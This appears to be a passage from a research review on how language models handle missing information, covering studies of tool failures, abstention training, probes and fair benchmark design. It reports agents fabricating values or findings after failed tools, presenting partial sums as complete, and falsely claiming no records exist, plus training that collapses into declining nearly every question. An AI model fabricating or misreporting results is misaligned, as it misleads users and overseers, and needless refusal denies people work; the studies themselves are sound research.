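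No published study appears to have probed how models represent selection or unrecorded causes. The closest, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), gave models causal questions whose stated evidence contradicted common sense, such as one set in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 97% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no replies were right only 35% to 53% of the time. But the evidence was enough to answer every question, so the study did not test whether models notice missing information.

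Probes that detect deleted numbers may not detect missing patients. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, probes transferred well between two maths datasets and between two sets of passages. When they were transferred between maths and passages, scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.94 depending on the model, layer and dataset. Probes trained on single questions also failed in conversations where the user revealed facts gradually. In 74% to 98% of those conversations, they indicated one or two turns too early that the model had enough information.

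Missing cases might even leave no signal. Language models process text through *attention*, which lets them draw on relevant parts of the input. *AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests that models struggle to identify deleted text because there is nothing for attention to focus on where the text used to be. A patient missing from the clinic's table poses the same problem, and here the model has no complete copy of the table for comparison.

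### An experiment with the clinic's table

To test for a signal, researchers could give a model the same 400 rows every time and vary only a note and a question. One note would say the clinic phoned 400 of its 1,000 patients at random and all of them answered. The other would say the rows came from the 400 patients who returned a form. The question would ask what share benefited, either among all 1,000 patients or among those who returned a form.

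| Note about the 400 rows | Share of all 1,000 patients | Share of patients who returned a form |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients, reached by phone | Settled, within about 3 points | Open |
| Patients who returned a form | Open | Settled |

The phone survey gives a good estimate for everyone but doesn't record who returned a form. The second row shows the clinic's original problem. Each note and each question appears equally often in the settled and open cases, so a classifier that adds up clues from individual words can't beat chance. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has combined the note with the question.

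Researchers should train the probe on clinics and test it on other subjects, such as restaurants that are still open. The five datasets that Du and colleagues built around Berkson's paradox could supply more examples of selection. As in *TRAPSBench*, the most informative cases would be those where the model gave a plain number even though the data left the question open. Removing the signal would show whether the model relied on it when declining to answer. Researchers could also replace the notes with a brief title such as "Returned forms", so that the model would have to work out who was missing.

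If the probe worked on open questions that the model had answered, and removing the signal made the model decline less often elsewhere, incentives or habit would be the more likely explanation. If probes on the same model worked for deleted numbers but not for missing patients, the missing inference would be more likely. A failed probe wouldn't be conclusive, because the model could hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Outside researchers could run the experiment only on open-weight models, so only the developers could run it on the closed models that declined most reliably in the test with two actions.

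## Does making a gap visible change the answer?

If models answer despite missing information because they don't notice it's missing, pointing out the gap without filling it should make them decline. Most tests of this idea use agents that call tools, because researchers can control what a tool returns when it has no answer.

### A search tool that reports failure

A search engine normally returns its best matches even if none of them answers the question, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what agents do when the search tool reports the failure.

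The experiment used 557 factual questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Deleting the articles that held the answer, along with any other passage that mentioned it, made a question unanswerable. The ordinary search tool still returned its usual number of passages, none of which contained the answer. Other versions of the tool returned an empty list, a message, or the same passages under a warning. The agents were not told in advance that the tool might respond in these ways.

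The agents Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly. Their instructions always allowed them to answer "unknown". The table shows how often, on average, they declined the unanswerable questions.

| What the tool returned | Declined |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| The passages, with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
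| The code, plus an explanation that the search found nothing reliable | 83.7% |
| The code and explanation, plus a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. When the agents kept the ordinary tool but were told to answer "unknown" if they lacked evidence, they declined more often, but still only 32.3% of the time.

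Wording mattered most for Haiku. On one of the two question sets, it declined 25% of the time after an empty list, 34% after the explanation and 70% after the suggestion. Qwen3-8B already declined more than 85% of the time after the empty list.

But the biggest difference in the table depends on whether the model saw the passages. Returning an empty list with no explanation raised declines by 55 points, while putting a warning above the passages raised them by 5. With the ordinary tool, 65% of wrong answers included a phrase copied from an irrelevant passage. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing irrelevant passages rather than from revealing the gap. The warning was also vague, so a firmer one might have worked better.

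### Agents that answered anyway

Other agents barely reacted. This table averages the two question sets and again gives the percentage of unanswerable questions declined.

| Agent | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, with instruction | Explanation | Explanation and suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
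| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | not tested | 1 | 5 |

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. Even when the tool returned a message that it had found nothing, they got 39% of the questions right and 43% wrong. Most of the remaining attempts ended without an answer. Answers were marked by text matching, so some of those marked wrong were probably right.

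This behaviour isn't clearly a mistake. The questions concern published facts, so a well-informed expert could answer them without the index, and many users would want the answer wherever it came from. But someone searching a company's own records would not want an answer from elsewhere, or would at least need to know that it came from memory. The required final line was only a few words long, which left no room to say so.

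The instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence worked better on these two models than any message from the tool, but it also reduced their right answers. Opus's wrong answers fell from 51% to 47% while its right answers fell from 41% to 26%, so it lost about four right answers for every wrong one it avoided. Sonnet's right answers fell by less than its wrong answers.

Search-R1 failed differently. Its developers trained this small model to use a search tool, rewarding correct answers and giving nothing for "unknown". Refusals made it search more, but it still gave a wrong answer about 94% of the time. In 72% of those cases, its reasoning included a finding it had never seen. After four refusals in a row, for example, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." The scoring view predicts roughly this, although the study didn't test the same model before its search training.

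### Gaps that memory can't fill

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*) gave four agents tasks using files and databases created for the experiment, so the agents couldn't know the contents from memory. In one test, they made the same step fail each time but varied what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Unsupported answer | No answer, or reported the problem |
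|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no sign that any was missing | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The first row closely resembles the clinic's short table. In one of the study's runs with partial data, an agent had to total a company's revenue but received only half the rows. It added them up and reported $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

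Revealing the failure more than halved the unsupported answers, mainly because the agents found the right answer more often. The rate at which they declined barely rose. Each task had another route to the data, and an agent that knew about the failure was more likely to look for it. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's rate of unsupported answers fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a message revealing the failure, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

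Kaynar and colleagues also told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Unsupported answers fell from 15% to 6% when the agent got a "permission denied" error, but they didn't fall when the tool returned partial data (38% before, 40% after). An agent can follow the instruction and still add up the rows of an incomplete table if it hasn't detected that data is missing. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the rate for partial data from 38% to 52%, presumably because reasoning had given them a chance to detect the gap.

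### When a mark isn't enough

Some ways of marking a gap work much better than others. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash request values, such as an account balance, from a tool that never returned a usable result. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value as the answer or gave a false reason for declining.

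The model was never dishonest when the tool's status field read "error". When the field read "ok", the model's dishonesty rate depended on what appeared in place of the value: 3.5% for a response that broke off early, 8.1% for an empty result, 23.3% for garbled characters and 45.3% for the word "[REDACTED]".

The last figure is surprising, since "[REDACTED]" is at least as visible as a blank cell. The 45% can include replies that pass the placeholder on as if it were the value, so the model may not have invented a balance every time. Even so, it was treating a mark of missing data as data. A mark seems to help only if the model takes it as a sign of failure.

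One added instruction cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. It required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. This resembles a no-opinion filter in a survey, which checks whether respondents have an opinion before asking for it. But every tool call in this benchmark failed, so the result doesn't show how often the model would wrongly write "FAILED" when a tool had returned usable data.

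*AbsenceBench* measured how much marking the gaps helps models find missing text, not whether it makes them decline to answer. It gave each model an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked for the missing ones. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. Inserted text was far easier to spot. When the researchers added lines from Harry Potter to poems, all three models they tested found almost every one.

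The researchers then put a placeholder wherever they had deleted something.

| Model | No mark | Row of underscores | "Missing line" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

Any mark helped, and a label that named the problem helped more than a blank. This fits the attention-based explanation in *AbsenceBench*, but placeholders would also help a person, who could look for the marks instead of comparing two documents line by line. Two of the models still scored below 63 with every gap labelled, so finding the gaps wasn't their only difficulty.

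### "Not measured" in a patient's record

A gap in the data is sometimes informative. Doctors order the tests they think a patient needs, so a missing test result can be a clue to how ill the patient seemed. In *Mind the data gap*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) examined whether language models can use such clues.

Ten models were given patients' laboratory results and asked for the probability of a hospital stay longer than a week, death in hospital, or readmission within 30 days. One version of each record left out any test nobody had run, and another listed those tests as "not measured during observation window". Some prompts also told the model to reason about why a test might be missing.

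A simple statistical model made better predictions when its inputs showed which tests were missing, so the marks did contain useful information. Some language models interpreted them sensibly. For example, GPT-OSS-20B noted that nobody had measured one patient's lactate and inferred that the doctors hadn't suspected severe sepsis or shock.

But the effect on predictions was inconsistent. Marking the gaps improved GPT-OSS-20B's predictions of long stays but worsened its predictions of death. With the added instructions, the mismatch between Qwen3-14B's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes grew by more than half. Predictions tended to improve in larger models and get worse in smaller ones, although with only ten models this pattern wasn't statistically significant.

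Kobayashi and colleagues measured how good the models' predictions were, not whether the models declined to answer. Declining would often have been the wrong response, because a doctor can estimate a patient's risk without every test. The study shows that seeing a gap and knowing what it implies are separate abilities.

### None exist, or none found?

Unlike an error message, an empty result can mean either that no matching records exist or that the query missed them. This ambiguity hardly mattered in the search experiment, because a question about who did something has an answer somewhere. But zero is a valid answer to "how many?", so an empty result seems to answer the question.

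*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in commercial databases. One search for vice presidents at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people when the query used the database's own term, "vp". The same search with "vice_president" returned zero people and no error, because the database didn't recognise the term.

The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer from such databases, and 94 attempts ended with an empty result that was wrong. In 41% of these attempts, the model told the user that no matching records existed, including 28% in which it did so without any hedge, sometimes replying with just "0". In another 12%, the model invented a figure. One reported that "5 to 7 million engineers" worked at American companies.

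Only 11 of the 94 attempts included a second try with a different term, and none succeeded. One model looked for people in "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the database filed them under "it". When the query was valid and returned real records, the models didn't claim that none existed, so the empty results evidently caused that claim. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated tools that failed silently, where 56.6% of valid responses were fabrications because agents treated empty results as real data.

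Some failures are even harder to notice. When Li and colleagues wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the database ignored that part of the query and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit. A careful user might be suspicious of an empty result, but probably not of a long list of real people.

The most effective remedy was to prevent the gap. One database's description of its "department" field gave a single example of an accepted term, and the models chose an unrecognised term in all 88 attempts. Once the researchers put the full list of accepted terms in the machine-readable description, there were no failures in 89 attempts. (The researchers are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the databases, and they declare this as a competing interest.)

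### Which explanations fit

Format and scoring can't easily explain how much the search agents changed. The agents had the same questions, training and permission to answer "unknown" whether or not the tool reported a failure, yet three of them went from answering most questions to declining most when it did. Scoring better explains the Search-R1 results, and format better explains the results with the "OK" or "FAILED" line.

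The partial-data results support the view that models fail to infer that data is missing. Agents often treated part of a table as the whole, and telling them to be honest made no difference until the failure was visible. Once they could see it, many responded sensibly.

Noticing the gap can't fully explain why models decline, though, because the warning above the passages had much less effect than the unexplained empty list. This difference fits the view that models take the easiest acceptable response. They can copy from irrelevant passages or add up partial tables, but they can't get an answer from an empty list unless the question is "how many?", which they can answer with zero. Some agents followed the suggestion to answer "unknown", which also fits this view because the suggestion made declining more clearly acceptable.

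The results for Sonnet and Opus partly support the view that answering is often better than declining, since many of their answers were right. But with 39% right and 43% wrong, answering from memory is better than declining only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The warning above the passages is probably the closest comparison to the clinic example. A note on the short table would leave all 400 replies in place, and a model could still easily calculate 80% from them, so a vague note might have little effect. A specific note, such as "600 of 1,000 patients did not reply", would be much harder to ignore, but none of these experiments tested one like it.

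### Something has to find the gap first

The researchers knew exactly which questions were unanswerable because they had deleted the answers themselves, and the search experiment relied on this knowledge. The tool never refused an answerable question, so its refusals couldn't reduce accuracy. A real search tool would have to detect its own failures.

The table shows three of the detectors Chandradevan and colleagues tried, all with Qwen3-8B on one question set. A question counts as flagged if the tool refused at least one search.

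| Detector | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions flagged by mistake | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Statistics on the search engine's relevance scores | 16.0% | 5.4% | 25.7% |
| A model that rates each passage's relevance | 46.3% | 8.2% | 45.1% |
| A language model that judges whether each passage supports an answer | 61.1% | 28.4% | 53.7% |
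| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 90.7% |

False alarms matter more when most questions have answers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. The language-model detector would flag about 61 of them, but it would also flag about 256 of the other 900, so roughly four flags in five would be wrong. Some false alarms do no harm, because the agent searches again or would have answered wrongly anyway. Others do harm, and on the second question set this detector cut Haiku's accuracy on answerable questions from 54% to 45%.

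Checking the answer afterwards doesn't help much with partial data either. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that compared the figures in an agent's answer with what its tools had returned. Across all types of failure, it cut unsupported answers from 17.3% to 10.8%, but for partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If a tool returns only half the rows, a sum of those rows still matches the tool's output, so the comparison finds no mismatch. The monitor also ran only after an error appeared, and partial data usually produced none.

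Often the only place to catch such a gap is where it arises. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 cases in which a tool appeared to work but left something out or misrepresented it. Of these, 52 arose in the interface that a database offers to other programs, and 25 in the code connecting that interface to the agent. One database's website shows how likely each molecule is to kill microbes, but its interface for programs omits those figures, so an agent has no sign that they exist. The agent in the audit generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be cut short. (The researchers looked for tools with suspected problems, so the count doesn't show how common such failures are.)

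Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, argues that databases should therefore report how complete each result is, since no model can infer a fact about completeness that the system never recorded. Suppose a query matches 343 accounts but returns only the first 100, and 12 of those are in Ohio. If the database also reports the total, the agent can calculate that between 12 and 255 of the 343 accounts are in Ohio, by the same reasoning that gave 32% to 92% for the clinic. Without the total, it can establish only that at least 12 are.

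Even this remedy covers only records that the database holds. If the clinic stored its returned forms in such a system and queried for all of them, the system would return 400 rows and correctly report that the result was complete. The 600 patients who did not reply would remain invisible unless someone had also recorded how many forms the clinic sent.

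## Does training on one kind of gap carry over to the other?

Nobody can mark every gap in advance, so a model that works with ordinary tables has to find some itself. Developers could try to train it to do this. Visible gaps are easier to label than invisible ones, so if training on visible gaps also taught a model to decline when a table only looks complete, developers would need fewer examples with invisible gaps.

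Whether training on visible gaps would carry over to invisible ones depends on which explanation is right. It should carry over if models can already check for gaps and merely lack a reason to, but not if they have only learned to react to particular marks. No published study appears to have tested this directly by training a model on deleted facts or irrelevant documents and then testing it on selected data or unidentifiable effects. Existing experiments test transfer between more similar kinds of gap.

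### How reinforcement learning removes declining

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every problem had an answer, and only correct answers were rewarded. After training, all four models declined fewer incomplete problems. On one set of altered word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three ended at 1% or less. The scoring view predicts this, because declining was never rewarded.

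The researchers then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems made unanswerable. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote them in one of five ways:

- deleting a key fact
- making a key fact vague, such as turning "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" into "the set of some positive integers"
- adding a condition that can't hold
- asking about something the problem never mentions
- removing the question itself.

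Even these labels were hard to get right, because confirming that a competition problem has no answer takes mathematical skill. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 problems and found that o3-mini had succeeded on 87% of them, so roughly one label in eight was probably wrong.

The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model declined after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after the version with unanswerable problems mixed in.

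| Model | Altered word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 |

The smallest model needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems before it declined most of them. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 5 percentage points on four of the five test sets, and by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, a set of competition problems.

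Some of that loss may come from the reward. Suppose one problem in ten is incomplete and a model can't distinguish these from the rest. Declining then earns 0.1 points on average. If the model solves only 5% of complete problems at some level of difficulty, answering earns 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045 points. The training therefore also encourages the model to decline problems that are merely hard. A model could get much of the reward by learning to recognise difficulty instead of missing information.

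### How far the habit spreads

After training only on maths, the models scored well on questions like "where are all aliens located?" (last column of the table). Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But this test included only questions without answers, so a model that had started declining every factual question would have scored 100%.

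Such questions are also easy to recognise. In tests for *Abstain-R1*, the untrained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct already declined 82% of them, but only 9% of the unanswerable questions in a more varied set. *Knowing When Not to Answer* gives another reason for doubt. Probes trained on these factual questions scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on altered maths problems, where 0.5 is guessing. Removing the influence of vocabulary raised the score to nearly 0.8 in three of the six models, so the two kinds of question may still share some internal signal.

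The training for *Abstain-R1* used the same altered maths problems, after a round of supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples from several subjects. Declining an unanswerable problem earned 0.3 points, and correctly naming what was missing earned another 0.7. On new questions from the same sources as the training data, the model went from declining 9% of the unanswerable ones to declining 68%. When the training included no unanswerable examples, it declined just 4% of these questions. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training, the share it declined rose only from 30% to 40%.

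Most of the 59-point gain may not come from the model getting better at detecting gaps. When the researchers instead put five worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, only one of them unanswerable, it declined 59%. A single unanswerable example can show a model that declining is allowed, even though it can't teach the model much about missing information.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to decline questions about when things happened. Supervised fine-tuning on the easier questions improved them somewhat on other subjects, but reinforcement learning made them overconfident on those subjects. *TIAR* reports that models trained to abstain declined at least 95% of questions whose answer nobody knows, but only about 61% of altered maths problems and 46% of questions with a false premise.

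Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for declining maths problems that all had answers, so the training data contained no signs of deleted information for it to learn. On AbstentionBench, the model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the prompts became more cautious. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. This is some of the better evidence for a general habit of caution, but F1 only lightly penalises declining too often. On a dataset where half the questions are unanswerable, a program that declined every question would score 0.67.

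That kind of collapse does happen in training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gave search agents a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining, and they ended up declining 99.9% of questions. A model that declines everything would also decline every question with a gap, whichever kind it was, so a rise in declines means little without the decline rate on answerable questions.

### From blank passages to irrelevant ones

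A developer can make a reading question unanswerable by deleting the passage, which leaves a visible blank, or by replacing it with a passage on a related subject that doesn't contain the answer. For example, a question about the Western Bloc might come with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained one set of probes on blanks and another on irrelevant passages, with the same questions and labels. They then tested both sets on questions that all had a passage.

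On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with unanswerable questions written by people, the probes trained on blanks scored 0.923 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.904 for Gemma-2-9B. The probes trained on irrelevant passages scored 0.947 and 0.934. So most of what the probes learned from a visible gap carried over to a less visible one.

The remaining loss was enough to hurt Qwen's results. When the researchers used the probes to decide which of its answers to replace with a decline, those trained on blanks lowered its overall score from 81.5 to 78.7. Those trained on irrelevant passages raised it to 82.7, a gain within the margin of error. Both kinds of probe helped Gemma. Testing the probes only on blanks would not have revealed the problem, because nearly all of them did almost perfectly there.

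Both sets of probes also relied on labelled examples with irrelevant passages, which the researchers used to convert the probes' scores into probabilities. In a smaller experiment without this step, probes were trained to separate questions with useful evidence from questions with no added evidence, then tested on questions with an irrelevant sentence added. They ranked useful evidence above irrelevant sentences almost perfectly, but with the original cut-off, their accuracy averaged only 59% to 64% across the two classes. A new cut-off raised this to about 90%.

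Probes only read a model's internal state, so they don't show what happens when training changes the model. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question, each time on one of four datasets. The model was right 91% of the time on new questions from the same dataset, but only 69% on the other three. Without fine-tuning, it was right 71% of the time when simply asked, so training on one dataset was slightly worse than no training when the questions came from another.

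The score of a fixed direction in the model's hidden states, calculated without changing the model, fell only from 82.5% to 80.2%. But this comparison makes the direction look better than it is, because Luo and colleagues set its cut-off at the middle of the scores for each new dataset. That works well only because exactly half the questions were unanswerable.

The results for one dataset, RepLiQA, suggest why fine-tuning failed to carry over. The model trained on it was right 99.7% of the time on RepLiQA but only 69.4% on SQuAD 2.0, where the model without fine-tuning scored 85.6%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify RepLiQA's unanswerable questions almost perfectly without seeing the passages. A model trained on such data can learn to recognize unanswerable questions from the questions alone, without learning to check the passage.

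### Gaps that nobody made

Deleting information is only one source of missing evidence. Cameras miss things without any help from researchers, and ClueProbe uses gaps of that kind. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, built it from 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips of everyday activities. (This is a different Zhang and Liu from those who trained the probes.)

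The clips show the answers to 661 of the questions. Another 429 are *guessable*, meaning that the answer isn't visible but something in the clip narrows it down. In one clip, only the neck of an instrument is visible, and the strings under the player's fingers suggest a guitar, a bass or a ukulele. The remaining 631 questions are unanswerable, such as one about the hair colour of someone wearing a head-mounted camera.

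Each gap also has a label for its cause. The table shows how often seven of the ten models declined unanswerable questions when the prompt let them answer, make a hedged guess or decline.

| Model | Hidden or out of frame | Too small or blurred | Before or after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.7 | 56.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.9 | 59.1 | 17.9 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 67.7 | 74.5 | 42.9 |
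| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.5 | 89.8 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.8 | 74.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (closed) | 84.1 | 65.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 91.9 | 75.5 | 91.8 |

An unreadable label is still visible in the picture, but an event before or after the clip leaves no trace in the frames. Seven of the eight open models declined least often when asked about an event outside the clip. The two closed models, however, declined those questions more often than questions about blurred objects, so evidently such models don't always have to overlook a gap that leaves no trace.

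The columns contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility. A question's wording can also reveal the gap. "For how long will the wearer boil these greens?" is plainly about the future, whereas nothing in the clinic's question points to the patients who didn't reply.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced some videos with a black clip or an unrelated one, using a prompt that didn't mention declining. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of questions about black clips and 59% of those about unrelated clips, but only 40% of a sample of naturally unanswerable questions. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 43%, 67% and 27%. Three smaller open models almost never declined at a black clip, so the contrast appears only in models that tend to detect missing evidence. A test made from black clips would have overestimated how well the closed models handle natural gaps.

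GPT-6.1 Terra declined 48% of the unanswerable questions when it had the video, but only 5% when the video was removed altogether. The prompt still asked for an answer based on the video, but the input no longer contained anything that looked blank or out of place.

### Training a model to guess

To see whether training could fix these failures, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B twice on the same 546 questions about household videos. The runs differed only in the target responses for the 147 guessable questions. One taught the model to decline them, and the other taught it to write "Probably" followed by a guess and the visible clue behind it. An extra run used the same guesses but showed each question under both the plain prompt and the prompt that offered three choices.

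| Response (%) | Before training | Trained to decline | Trained to guess | Trained to guess, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable: appropriate guess | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40.4 | 50.2 |
| Guessable: declined | 51.3 | 91.6 | 30.8 | 17.5 |
| Answerable: correct answer | 89.3 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 88.0 |
| Answerable: declined | 2.7 | 15.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 86.8 | 99.2 | 87.3 | 80.2 |
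| Black clip: declined | 99.5 | not tested | 95.0 | 63.5 |

Training the model to decline made it reject 92% of the guessable questions and about one in six of the answerable ones. Training it to guess raised appropriate guesses from 1.6% to 40.4% without increasing false declines, but it also turned some correct answers into hedged ones.

The guessing carried over to new kinds of video. All the training clips came from a collection filmed with fixed cameras, but appropriate guesses also rose from 1.6% to 41.5% on clips from head-mounted cameras. The model also guessed more on 300 questions from another benchmark, STAR, about what a person would do next. It guessed on 1% of these before training and 74% afterwards. About a third of the guesses were right.

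The experiment doesn't show whether training on one type of gap helps with another, because the training set included all three, but the results by type are encouraging. Before training, the model declined 90% of unanswerable questions about blurred objects and 77% of those about events outside the clip. After it learned to guess, it declined 87% and 86%. A few hundred examples, some with invisible gaps, nearly removed the difference, as we'd expect if the model had simply lacked rewards for handling such gaps.

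Learning to guess also made the model speculate more often on questions it should have declined. It declined only 41% of unanswerable questions about why something happened, down from 71%. Black clips weren't in the training data either, and the version trained with both prompts declined only 63.5% of questions about them. So training on natural gaps can make a model less likely to decline when a gap is obvious.

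### Marks of deletion or a general check

A model trained on examples made by deleting information can learn to look for the signs that deletion leaves. In a maths problem, these may be an undefined symbol or a sentence unconnected to the rest. In a reading passage, the sign may be a blank. Spotting these signs earns the full reward in training but doesn't help with the clinic's short table, which has none of them.

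Carry-over could fail even if a model learned more than surface signs. From incomplete maths problems, it might learn to list the numbers a calculation needs and check that each one is there. The clinic's table supplies both numbers needed to divide 320 by 400, so the model would accept the 80% as sound. It would catch the gap only if it started from the question, which is about all 1,000 patients, and checked whether the table had an outcome for each of them instead of for only 400.

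The best argument that training does carry over is that deleted facts can teach part of the general check for whether a problem can be answered. In one problem from Shi and colleagues, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out the fact that the numbers start at 1. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, it wrote that infinitely many sets of numbers would give the same average, so the missing number couldn't be determined.

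A careful reader needs the same reasoning for the clinic's table. Practice with varied deletions could plausibly strengthen the second half of the four-step check, which is to compare the answers in two worlds that fit the data. The deletions give much less practice with the first half, which is to look for a process that kept cases out, because a maths problem usually has no such process.

If so, training on deleted facts should help most when a note or story mentions the missing cases, and least when the table appears alone. This is a guess, but it fits the probe results, where learning carried over well to nearby gaps and unreliably to distant ones.

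Developers could also train on invisible gaps directly. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 93.5% on a benchmark of causal problems after reinforcement learning on synthetic problems, and it coped with rephrased questions and noisy data. This suggests models can learn the rules of causal inference through such training, but the results don't show whether they learn to recognise when the data can't determine an effect.

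Direct training would need varied examples too. If the answer were "cannot be determined" for every training table with nonrespondents, a model could learn to decline whenever a survey had any. It would then decline even when the manager asked whether at least 30% of the clinic's patients had benefited, although the 320 positive replies are enough to answer yes.

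## How to test both kinds of gap fairly

Most of the evidence so far compares different questions or different kinds of material. A fair test would leave out the same information once visibly and once invisibly, keep everything else fixed, and count needless declines as carefully as missed gaps.

### Three versions of one table

Suppose the clinic does know how all 1,000 patients fared, and 620 of them benefited. That includes 320 of the 400 who returned a form and 300 of the 600 who didn't. A researcher can turn this record into three tables, each with the note "Forms sent: 1,000".

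| | Rows | Blanks | What share of all patients benefited? | Did at least 30% benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 1,000 | 0 | 62% | Yes |
| Visible gap | 1,000 | 600 | Open (32% to 92%) | Yes |
| Invisible gap | 400 | 0 | Open (32% to 92%) | Yes |

The last two tables lack the same 600 outcomes. If a model declines one more often than the other, the cause must be either how the gap looks or the length of the table, which researchers could check separately. The true share is 62%, so a model that answers "80%" has evidently left out the missing patients.

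The question about 30% tests for models that decline whenever they see a blank. Such a model would appear to do very well if declining were the right response to every table with blanks.

Existing tests use parts of this design. The video test matched its frame sets, and *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) has 800 pairs in which an answerable and an unanswerable question share a paragraph. *AgentAbstain* pairs 263 tasks with versions that differ in one detail, and its main score gives credit only if an agent handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can't score above 25%. None of these tests includes a visible and an invisible version of the same gap.

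### Randomising the option to decline

Survey researchers test question wording with a *split ballot*, which gives different versions of a question to random parts of the sample. A test of models could vary the option to decline in the same way. Some prompts would offer no such option, some would add "cannot tell", and some would first ask whether the table can answer the question, like a full filter. Nothing carries over between fresh conversations, so a model, unlike a person, can receive every combination. With 200 sets of tables, three versions, two questions and three formats, the test would produce 3,600 replies per model.

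Tests should also vary the position and wording of the "unknown" option. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the abstention rate was 92.6% when "unknown" came first in the list and about 95% when it came later.

Models can also be biased toward a particular answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and also whether it was a mistake. Four of the 16 models tested this way had seemed reluctant to act, but were mostly biased toward the word "No". So some filters should be worded as "Does the table settle the question?" and others as "Is anything missing?"

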